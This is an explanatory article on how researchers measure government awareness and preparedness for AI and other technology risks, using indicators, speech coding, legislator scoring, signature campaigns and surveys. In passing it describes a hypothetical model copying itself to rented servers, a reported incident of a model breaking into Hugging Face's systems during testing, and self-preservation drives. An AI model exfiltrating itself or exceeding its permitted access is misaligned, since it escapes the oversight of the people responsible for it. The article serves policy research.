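# How to measure whether governments understand and are prepared for advanced technology risks

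## What government awareness and preparedness mean, and how each can be measured

New technologies can create dangers on a scale that only governments can plan for, such as engineered pathogens, quantum computers able to break today's encryption, and the failure or misuse of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Awareness is the degree to which a government's decision-makers know of such a risk, understand how it could cause harm, and take it into account. Preparedness is the degree to which a government has the legal powers, responsible bodies, plans, staff, money and practice to prevent the harm or respond to it. Nobody can observe either directly, so researchers, auditors and international bodies infer them from evidence such as speeches, survey answers, statutes, budgets and the results of exercises.

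Official definitions often include awareness in preparedness. *Preparedness* (2017), an entry in the terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines it as "the knowledge and capacities" that governments and others develop to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. A score based on that definition would give the same middling mark to a government that understands the risks but can do little about them and to one that has strong powers but doesn't know when to use them. The two need different remedies, because briefings help a government that lacks knowledge, but only legislation can supply a missing legal power.

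The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, distinguishes three capacities that the US federal government needs for AI risks: situational awareness, agile policymaking and incident response. It defines situational awareness as the ability to detect, analyse and communicate emerging risks. This is closer to a capacity to find out about risks, through a government's own testing staff, access to AI models and incident reports, and it belongs partly to preparedness. An agency may have excellent means of finding out about risks even if the minister above it has never read its work.

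### The steps within each

Both conditions come in degrees, and different evidence bears on each step.

| Step | Evidence that it has happened | Why the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness: having heard of the risk | A survey answer, a mention on the record | Recognising a phrase takes no knowledge |
| Awareness: attending to it | Salience, the share of speeches or meetings that deal with it | Attention can be shallow or borrowed from the news |
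| Awareness: understanding how harm would occur | An explanation of the chain of events from technology to injury | A good briefer can supply the words |
| Awareness: using that understanding in decisions | A decision that came out differently because of it | Officials may cite research for a choice already made |
| Preparedness: legal authority | A statute or emergency power that covers the act | Courts may read the power narrowly |
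| Preparedness: a responsible body | A named lead with a mandate | Another body may claim the same role |
| Preparedness: plans | Written procedures with triggers and contacts | The plan may fit a different emergency |
| Preparedness: staff and money | Filled posts and money spent | The staff may lack the right skills |
| Preparedness: practised ability | Performance in exercises and real incidents | An exercise may be easier than the real thing |

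For example, an AI model might help someone make a pathogen. A minister who recognises the phrase "AI biorisk" has heard of this risk, and one who asks for a briefing is giving it attention. A minister who understands it knows which obstacles a model could remove for an amateur and which would remain, and sees that the government could intervene through the firms that sell synthetic DNA. The minister uses that understanding by funding the screening of DNA orders with money that would otherwise have been spent elsewhere.

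The last link, from knowledge to decision, is the hardest to establish. *The Last 20 Years of Empirical Research on Government Utilization* (Nelson, Lindsay and Bozeman, 2023) reviews studies of how governments use academic social science. The first two of its eight recommendations are for better measures of use and more agreement on what researchers are trying to measure.

Countries tend to have the early steps of preparedness, such as laws and policies, more often than later ones, such as incident reporting and joint exercises. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on frontier AI, roughly the most capable models of their time and the systems built on them. More than half had relatively stable laws, policies and ethical rules. Only 7 reached that standard on an indicator covering governing structures, resources and implementation,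 6 on incident reporting, and 7 on sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. The method may explain some of the drop, because the assessors counted only arrangements that the public can verify, and governments publish their statutes but often keep emergency plans and exercise results secret.

### Four combinations

Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself from its developer's servers to rented computers in a commercial data centre. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that a government would need to settle in advance who would detect the escape, which agency would be responsible for dealing with it, and what legal powers could be used to stop it. Four imaginary governments might respond as follows.

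- Aware and prepared: ministers took a briefing on this kind of escape last year. A statute lets a named agency order a data centre to cut off a customer, and the duty staff rehearsed the order in the spring. They issue it within hours.
- Aware but unprepared: the prime minister has given speeches about losing control of AI, and officials can describe how it would unfold. No statute reaches the data centre, and nobody on the government's staff can examine the model, so ministers wait for the developer to tell them how bad it is.
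- Prepared but unaware: no one in the cabinet has heard that a model might copy itself. The national cyber response team notices strange traffic, takes it for an ordinary intrusion, and uses a general emergency power to disconnect the machines.
- Neither: officials learn of the escape from a journalist and spend the first week working out which ministry deals with data centres.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a close parallel to the aware but unprepared case. In a role-played crisis, the government could not assess a model's risks independently and had to rely on the developer's voluntary, possibly biased account.

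A country can be prepared for a risk it has never considered, because much of emergency response is general. Hospitals treat patients whatever the origin of the pathogen, and cyber teams isolate infected machines whether a person or a program broke in. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how much this general capacity would help in AI emergencies. They took a list of capabilities, or specific things a government can do in a crisis, and judged for each AI scenario whether a competent government could field the capability in time without special preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 36% for AI-enabled cyberattacks, 38% for AI-enabled biological threats, and 62% for loss of control over an AI system. The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice, so the percentages are rough. The ordering is easier to believe,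 since states have long employed people to deal with outbreaks and intrusions, but hardly anyone to contain an AI model.

This kind of luck has limits. Mengesha and colleagues rated each capability from the point at which a well-meaning government would know, and agree, that it should act. A government with no awareness of the risk may reach that point late, or may misunderstand the threat it is acting on. British planners had prepared for an influenza pandemic and made the second mistake when COVID-19 spread through people without symptoms. Similarly, the cyber team in the third hypothetical disconnects the machines it can see but has no reason to look for further copies.

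### Why awareness is not agreement

An official who has studied a catastrophic AI scenario and rejects it for stated reasons is aware of the risk. She might conclude, for example, that current models could not keep paying for servers without someone noticing, and record what evidence would change her mind. A colleague who calls AI a threat to human survival because he read it in a headline, but cannot describe how that would happen, is less aware. An indicator based only on how alarmed officials are would rank him above her. It would measure opinion, so a government could raise its score by changing its rhetoric.

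Surveys can measure familiarity with a concept separately from agreement with claims about risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts that did both. It measured familiarity on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". One concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many accepted the conclusion without knowing the argument for it well. Familiarity did not guarantee agreement either, since 29% of those more familiar with the concept still expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others.

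Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. The data support this only weakly. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. People who are already worried about AI risk may also be more likely to read the research.

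In a survey, who responds matters as much as how they respond. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents to one large survey of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because, he said, many of them took the existential-risk view for granted. He had clearly considered the subject, but a count of alarmed respondents would not show that.

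An evaluator also cannot use forecasting skill to determine which level of alarm is best informed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a follow-up to a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, found that correlations between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Only 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by then, so this finding could change. The same exercise did show that some parts of awareness have right and wrong answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts in the field had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, 2.3%. An evaluator can check an official's understanding of what AI systems do now, but not an estimate of catastrophe by 2100.

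Governments can also prepare for a risk without agreeing that it will occur. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) scores 31 jurisdictions on their preparations for the possibility that AI systems become sentient, without taking a position on whether this will ever happen. The United Kingdom scored highest, with 49 points out of 100.

### Indicators

An indicator is an observable fact or number that serves as evidence of something that can't be observed directly. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for building a set of indicators. The researcher defines an outcome, identifies the qualities that should produce it, and then picks something measurable to stand in for each quality. For a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals, the paper suggests, among other indicators, the number of people there who use GitHub,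 a website where programmers store and share code. This figure is cheap to collect and current, but most programmers are not security specialists.

Indicators can measure inputs, activities or results. Inputs are what a government puts in, such as money, posts and laws. Activities are what it does with them, and results are what changes in the world. For a public institute that tests AI models, the budget is an input, the number of models tested is an activity, and a dangerous flaw repaired before release is a result. Inputs are the easiest to count but the weakest evidence of performance. Results are the strongest evidence, but catastrophes are rare, and a decade without one may be due to either preparation or luck. Evaluators therefore often have to rely on smaller-scale results, from exercises or minor incidents.

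Even a good score may not show whether a country has done enough. When Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework on Australia, they had no defined ideal to compare the country with, and many of their data were rankings, in which a country can place high because others are worse.

### Validity and reliability

An indicator has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. Problems often start with how a term is defined. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review that found 101 definitions for 69 terms for advanced AI, cites research showing that the definition of "AI research" affects which metrics evaluators use, and so which country appears to be ahead. Scores can also be hard to interpret when an indicator combines several things. One used by the World Internet Conference combines governing structures, resources, "willingness to govern" and the capacity to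 implement, so a low score could mean that a government lacks resources or that it is unwilling to govern.

An indicator can also become less valid over time. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed processing speed, at first 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the threshold, and according to LawAI, officials had to revise it six times within a decade. An indicator that counts government tests of "frontier" models would lose validity in the same way if it defined "frontier" by a fixed threshold.

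A score has predictive validity if it forecasts the outcome it is meant to forecast. Testing this requires scores from before an event and a fair measure of how each country fared in it. There has been no such test for an AI catastrophe, which is why evidence from pandemics is so important. An indicator can have predictive validity without construct validity. National income, for example, might forecast losses in a disaster quite well without measuring preparedness at all.

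Reliability between raters is whether two people who apply the same rules to the same material reach the same score. Raw agreement flatters them. Suppose two readers each mark 10% of a set of speeches as mentioning catastrophic AI risk. If both marked at random they would still agree 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

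κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Readers who agreed on 91% of the speeches would score only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Ratings of what a government could do in a crisis are harder to make reliable than counts of speeches because they rest on judgement. Mengesha and colleagues had raters write their reasons before giving scores and used scales of only two or three points. For a larger panel, they recommend giving different raters overlapping cases, and having one person argue each case in words while another turns the arguments into scores, so that differences in scores reflect different judgements rather than different ways of using the scale. These steps don't make a measure valid, since two readers may agree perfectly on how often members of a parliament say "AI" without learning whether those members understand the risk.

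### Whose awareness, whose powers

Most of these measurements need a smaller unit than "government" as a whole. Legislators pass statutes and approve budgets, ministers sign emergency orders, officials write briefings and plans, and agencies detect problems and act on them. Knowledge does not automatically pass from one group to another. If an agency's engineers understand a risk thoroughly but the minister who must sign the order has never heard of it, averaging the two would suggest a moderately aware government and hide the minister's ignorance. A composite index, which merges many indicators into one score, can hide similar gaps. *The Sentience Readiness Index* shows how wide such differences can be across a society. In every jurisdiction, the research environment was the strongest category, and the readiness of professions such as law and healthcare was the weakest.

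AI researchers and policymakers may not mean the same thing by "AI". LawAI cites a study in which researchers tended to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often used definitions based on human-like performance. A survey that asks both groups about "risks from AI" without defining the term may compare answers about different things.

Which part of government to assess depends on the decision under study. It may be one agency and one minister for the power to cut off a data centre, and it is the legislature for a budget. In a federation, the police and hospitals that would respond may answer to a state or province. The date of the assessment also matters, because after an election the agency keeps its statute and most of its staff, but the new minister may not yet have been briefed.

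## Measuring attention through speeches, statements and signatures

Legislators leave a fuller public record than most officials. Many parliaments publish transcripts of their debates, and members also question witnesses, give interviews and sign open letters. Researchers use this record mainly to measure salience, the share of attention a subject receives. With more careful coding, researchers can also learn what a speaker thinks the danger is and what they want done about it.

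### From transcripts to percentages

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied how politicians in 33 national parliaments talk about AI and work. Their five-step method would be much the same for any other subject.

1. Collect the texts. They gathered 1,514,950 speeches from January 2023 to April 2026, leaving out procedural remarks and anything said by the chair. To keep countries comparable, they used only full debates of the lower chamber, or of the single chamber where a country has one.
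2. Retrieve candidates. Dictionaries of terms for AI, automation and related technologies, in many languages, picked out 19,411 speeches. The dictionaries were deliberately broad, because a later step can remove an irrelevant speech but cannot recover one that the search missed.
3. Code the candidates. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, read each speech in its original language and judged whether it connected AI to work. The model had no information about the speaker's party or the researchers' hypotheses. It marked 5,317 speeches as relevant.
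4. Check the coding. The lead human coder classified 538 speeches independently, and the model agreed on 97.8% of them. Of the speeches that the model marked as relevant, 96.9% were (its precision), and it caught 95.7% of those that the human marked (its recall, or sensitivity).
5. Divide by the total. The result is a share of all speeches, which allows for the fact that some parliaments talk more than others.

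Speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, and the share of these that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2% to just under 0.6%.

The more quotable figures, 1.06% and 1.70%, are less certain because they count the candidates from step 2, before any coding, and so include whatever the dictionaries picked up by mistake. The accuracy figures apply only to the later judgement about work, and even there accuracy depends on how difficult the material is. When a second human coder went through 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen because they were hard to classify, agreement with the model fell to 85.8%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68 on these speeches and 0.95 on the main sample.

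Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes a simpler count, with no coding or division. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives the number of legislative sessions whose records contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", so ten mentions in one session count once. Across 75 countries and territories, the total rose 21.3%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. Spain came first with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. A reader cannot tell whether Spanish legislators were more interested in AI or just met more often without knowing how many sessions each legislature held.

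The 2024 figure is the latest in this series. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead measures attention in the US Congress by counting witnesses at hearings on AI. There were 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025.

### Correcting for coding errors

Errors in coding matter most when the subject is rare, as catastrophic AI risk is in most parliaments. Two rates describe a coder's errors. Sensitivity is the proportion of relevant speeches that the coder catches, and specificity is the proportion of irrelevant speeches that the coder correctly rejects. The share that a researcher observes is a mixture of correct catches and false alarms:

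observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a coder marks 2% of speeches as being about catastrophic AI risk, and correctly classifies 90% of relevant speeches (a sensitivity of 0.90) and 99% of irrelevant ones (a specificity of 0.99). The true share is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.89, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 speeches, the coder would flag 200, of which about 99 would be false alarms, so the measured share is nearly double the true one.

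The answer depends heavily on specificity. The table keeps the observed share at 2% and the sensitivity at 0.90.

| Specificity | Corrected share | False alarms among the 200 flagged speeches |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 2.2% | 0 |
| 0.995 | 1.7% | 49 |
| 0.990 | 1.1% | 99 |
| 0.985 | 0.6% | 149 |
| 0.980 | 0% | 200 |

Checking a few hundred speeches is not enough to tell which row applies. If a coder wrongly flags 5 out of 500 irrelevant speeches, the best estimate of specificity is 0.99, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.977 to 0.997. Across that interval, the true share could be anything from zero to about 1.9%. Researchers who study a rare subject therefore need to check thousands of irrelevant speeches as well as the relevant ones.

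Chueri and Törnberg's two-stage design avoids much of this problem. The model coded only the candidate speeches, 27.4% of which were relevant, so false alarms could not swamp the real cases. Their published rates fit a benchmark in which the model caught 154 of 161 relevant speeches and wrongly flagged 5 of 377 irrelevant ones, a specificity of 0.987. Correcting for these error rates with the formula raises the relevant share only from 27.4% to 27.6%. With the same specificity across all 1.5 million speeches, the model would have raised about 20,000 false alarms, nearly four times the number of speeches it marked as relevant. It would probably do better in practice, because speeches on unrelated subjects such as fishing quotas are easier to reject than speeches about industrial robots.

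Trends are more reliable than levels. If the error rates stay constant, the false alarms cancel out when a researcher subtracts one year's share from another's, and the true rise in percentage points is at least as large as the observed one. A trend becomes misleading when those rates change, as could happen if ministers began to describe every new hospital system as "AI-powered" and a keyword search counted each announcement.

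### What speakers diagnose and what they propose

Chueri and Törnberg coded each relevant speech for whether the speaker presented AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity for them, or both. They separately coded what the speaker wanted done, under four headings: regulating or restricting AI, supporting its adoption and investing in it, training workers, and compensating those who lose out.

Support for adoption and investment made up 55.2% of the responses, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. Party families raised AI and work about equally often but differed greatly in what they said about it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis presented AI as a threat, compared with around a third of those from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties. Taiwan's parliament had some of the highest salience in the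 study, and its members leaned strongly towards seeing AI as an opportunity. A ranking by salience alone would put Taiwan near the top, but it wouldn't show that most of this attention was to something other than danger.

The diagnosis is more useful than the proposed remedy for measuring awareness, because officials can recognise the same risk without agreeing on what to do about it. A coder who looked only for calls to regulate would miss an official who had studied the risk and preferred to spend money on defences. Proposals can also differ in emphasis from the diagnosis, as they did among social democrats in the study, who mentioned threats and opportunities at similar rates but whose proposals leaned towards adoption.

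Diagnosis, too, reflects more than knowledge. Members of governing parties were more likely than opposition members to call AI an opportunity, even after Chueri and Törnberg adjusted for party family, country and year. This does not prove that taking office changes what politicians say, but if taking office does have that effect, a party could appear less aware of a risk just because it won an election.

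The study covers AI and work, so it doesn't show how often parliaments discuss catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted pathogens or loss of control over AI systems. Lost jobs and incomes accounted for 53.1% of the content about threats, and the rest concerned control over workers, falling behind in the AI economy and skills gaps. A researcher could reuse the method with different categories, such as deliberate misuse, loss of control, and whether the speaker explains how the harm would happen. The human benchmark would have to be larger, because these categories are probably much rarer than talk about jobs.

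### Scoring individual legislators

A percentage for a whole parliament doesn't show which members understand a risk. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 analysis, tried to identify such members across the whole US Congress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.

The analyst used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements about AI, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score those statements on three scales: how seriously the member takes AGI, how concerned the member is about a risk to humanity as a whole, and how far competition with China drives the member's views. On the China scale, 0 meant the member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant, 50 meant competition with China was one motive among others, and 100 meant it was the only motive. The exercise cost roughly $300.

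About 20 members of Congress (4%), from both parties, took AGI seriously. At least five of them, all Republicans, were concerned only with losing a race against China. Without the separate scales, these five would have looked as aware of the dangers of AGI as Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s and talks about the safety of the technology itself.

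Claude found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members of Congress. The analyst rightly left them out of the plots rather than scoring them as zero, since a member can know about a subject without having spoken on it. But because they make up more than a quarter of Congress, the share of all members who take AGI seriously could be anywhere from about 4%, if none of the 151 do, to about 32%, if all of them do. The true share is presumably much closer to 4%, but that is a guess.

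The analyst checked many of the quotes against their sources and found one minor mistake. The analyst also looked over some of the scores, which seemed reasonable but noisy. There was no human-coded set of members to compare with, so the scoring's sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated.

A June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party provides a partial check. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* identifies seven members who raised serious questions there about advanced AI. Three of them, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Jill Tokuda and Nathaniel Moran, are on the list of about 20. Dusty Johnson is not, though he told the hearing that "anybody who doesn't feel urgency around this issue is not paying attention". He may have had dangers other than AGI in mind, or the search may have missed his remarks. Tokuda's inclusion is based on very few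 public statements. With so little text per person, one question at a hearing could determine how a member is classified.

### Signatures

Signing a public statement is riskier for a politician than mentioning AI in a speech, because journalists and opponents can quote the statement for years and the signer can't easily claim to have meant something else. A signature should therefore be better evidence that the politician cares about the subject.

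The largest recent example comes from ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Its staff brief British parliamentarians one at a time and ask them to sign a short statement. An evaluation by lgonza and a co-author reports that 125 had signed by 5 May 2026, sixteen months after the campaign began approaching them. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories in the Commons made up about 7% of its 650 members.

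Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when ControlAI briefed them, about 48.5% signed afterwards. This rate excludes everyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. It also excludes those who never agreed to meet, who were probably less interested, so it does not apply to Parliament as a whole. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, so briefings can account for only about 80 of the signatures.

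The evaluators disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. Much of their data also came from ControlAI. Outsiders can easily check the number of signatories, because the signatures are public, but the number of meetings and the conversion rate are harder to verify.

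In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez argues for treating signatures as evidence of awareness. She leads ControlAI's work with the UK Parliament and regards a public stance as a verifiable signal that politicians understand the issue, care about it and want others to know. An outsider can verify that they signed, but understanding is harder to infer. The statement reports that leading scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, claims that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. One politician might sign mainly because she supports the regulation, and another might understand the whole statement but refuse because she opposes the regulation. Chueri and Törnberg's coding would separate these two people, but using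 signatures to measure awareness would misclassify the better-informed one as unaware.

Signing also became less risky as the campaign went on. According to García Martínez, the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, partly because they had no colleagues to point to. Staff and members of Parliament had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues, constituents sent more emails, and each new signature took less work. The hundredth signer took less risk than the fifth, so the hundredth signature is weaker evidence of conviction.

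Signature counts reflect lobbying effort as well as awareness. About three people worked on the British campaign. In the United States, ControlAI had the equivalent of 1.2 staff, who met 18 members of Congress in about nine months. Comparing signatures between the two countries would therefore partly compare staffing levels. Comparisons over time have the same problem, since a campaign that hires another adviser will probably collect more names even if nothing else changes. lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge its efficiency, which is a sensible use of the numbers but doesn't measure what Parliament knows.

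An evaluator could separate the effect of briefings from that of news by inviting parliamentarians to briefings in random order and comparing those already briefed with those still waiting. Both groups would see the same news, so a difference in their later questions and speeches would show the effect of the briefings. The evaluator could also look for unprompted acts, such as a written question about AI risk from a parliamentarian whom no campaign had approached.

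Other public commitments require more than signing a general statement. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It was drafted with ControlAI's input, and eleven members co-sponsored it. In September, more than 70 members of the two houses asked the prime minister to back Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI drafted that bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). These counts suggest that support shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific, although they are not strictly comparable because they cover partly different people and procedures.

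### When words are poor evidence of awareness

Politicians may vote differently from how they speak. At the time of the June 2025 hearing, Congress was considering a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Transformer thought showed a lack of awareness. The House had already passed an earlier version of the bill by one vote, and the Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July. A reader commenting on the scoring of Congress similarly warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

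Votes can also mislead. The moratorium was part of a large budget bill, so a member might have voted for the bill because of its other contents. A member can also understand the risk and still oppose a particular law. Votes are most useful for finding a pattern across several bills, preferably ones that deal only with AI.

Talk about AI is only loosely related to legislation. Stanford HAI found that countries whose legislatures mention AI more also tend to pass more AI laws. Spain had the most mentions from 2016 to 2024, at 1,200, and passed 11 AI laws, while Portugal and Russia passed 20 each with fewer mentions.

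In Britain, the signatures had not changed the government's position by the autumn of 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that ministers said a ban on superintelligence was not the right approach and rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI models. Sobel's proposal was a private member's bill, which rarely becomes law without government support. ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers and members of the Lords, who can raise an issue but do not control the government's programme, so a measure of their awareness is a poor guide to what ministers will do.

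Ministers can be aware of warnings about AI without fully accepting them. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, said he took warnings of human extinction seriously. He listed cyberattacks, biochemical threats and models that exceed their instructions among his concerns, but thought it would take several large logical steps to get from those to an existential threat. The article also reports that US President Donald Trump called talk of AI risks a hoax. A keyword count would record one mention for each man, although Narayan took the risks seriously and Trump dismissed them.

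Well-informed officials may stay silent for security reasons. A minister who has read a classified assessment of how AI could help someone disable a power grid has good reason not to describe it in a debate. Members of intelligence committees may also be less free to speak than colleagues who know less. A low count of public statements is therefore weakest as evidence of ignorance among the officials whose knowledge might matter most in an emergency.

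Records of meetings can fill some of the gap, since a count of speeches leaves meetings out. lgonza and a co-author found at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department responsible for technology, industry representatives outnumbered all others in such meetings by 8.7 to 1. These records show who had access to ministers, but not what the ministers learned. They also omit informal contacts and meetings with special advisers.

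A legislature can also seem silent because a dataset leaves out some of its debates. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised the threat from superintelligence in two debates, one of them about an international moratorium. Neither would appear in Chueri and Törnberg's data, which for the UK cover only the Commons. The data also leave out US committee hearings, where much of Congress's detailed discussion of AI takes place.

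Finally, people can mention a risk without understanding it. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs AI systems to deceive their users or resist shutdown. She also quotes an advocate in Washington who said the director of a congressional district office had asked for material explaining what a data centre is. People with these gaps in knowledge could still hear a speech about superintelligence, or give one that somebody else had written.

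Coders can raise the standard by counting only speeches that explain how the harm would happen. Tokuda's question at the June 2025 hearing, about whether a state that lost control of its own systems could create an independent AI actor that other countries would have to deal with, would probably pass. But a member may be reading out a question from an assistant. Follow-up questions are better evidence, because the member has to respond to an answer nobody could script in advance. A survey can test comprehension more directly, if legislators agree to take part.

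## Measuring understanding through surveys and forecasts

Researchers can use a survey to ask every official the same question, including those who never mention AI in public, and can promise them anonymity. This is useful in a legislature where members keep to a party position. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found that views on AI in the US Congress now largely follow party lines, so a member's statements may reveal little about her own understanding.

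### Four kinds of question

Surveys can measure whether people have heard of a risk, how much it concerns them, what they know about it, or how likely they think it is. The table gives an example question for each, all about the risk that somebody uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon.

| Kind | Sample question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Having heard of it | Before today, had you heard that AI models might help someone make a biological weapon? (yes / no / not sure) | People may say yes to seem informed |
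| Concern | How concerned are you that someone will do this in the next five years? (1 to 5) | The answer takes no knowledge |
| Factual knowledge | Some specialists accept that AI can design a pathogen but doubt that this adds much danger. What do they see as the main obstacle? (computing costs / producing and spreading the pathogen / finding its genome / don't know) | One guess in three is right |
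| Forecast | What is the probability that a G7 government will publicly confirm such a case before 1 January 2029? (0 to 100%) | Nobody can mark it until the case occurs or 2029 arrives |

The answer to the knowledge question is producing and spreading the pathogen, which an official can know without sharing the specialists' doubts.

Concern varies between groups for reasons other than knowledge. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that asked about the same statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. About 70% of US voters agreed in 2023, but about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

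Officials' ratings of their own understanding measure confidence, so they can't replace questions that test knowledge. A modest expert could give a lower rating than an overconfident novice. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which used this kind of self-rating, found that only 23% of British members of Parliament felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society.

### The Institute for Security and Technology survey

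In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, published *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. The survey had about 70 questions and relied mainly on questions about respondents' concerns and on their forecasts. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and some had been under secretaries or generals.

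The Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, has a position on the subject. It is behind a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely. IST's policy is that funders do not determine its conclusions, and staff of the Forecasting Research Institute helped design and analyse the survey.

The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. It closed just before news broke that, during a security test, an OpenAI model had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers reported their own incidents in the following weeks. Tkeshelashvili has said she is sure these events would have influenced the results, so the survey is best treated as a baseline from before they became public.

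Respondents' median best guess for when AGI would arrive was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The survey described AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, which is more demanding than matching people at most cognitive work. Respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

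*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, reports that 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050. In the full report, 26% put the chance at 10% or higher.

Respondents also stated how large a risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. The headline result, that 61% placed the risk at or above their own limit, counts only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range, and 22 in a lower one. The 61% is therefore 34 people, or about 31% of everyone surveyed. The nine who chose the same range twice may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit but still within that range.

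Some public summaries confused probabilities with shares of respondents. According to the press release, 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control, but 33% was the median probability they gave. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, but a median of 33% means at least half of them thought it probably would not.

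### A capability that few ranked as a threat

In the same survey, 87% of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from open-source data, but only 6% ranked this among the top three AI threats to US national security. IST suggests that respondents may have lacked the technical expertise to see the capability as a risk.

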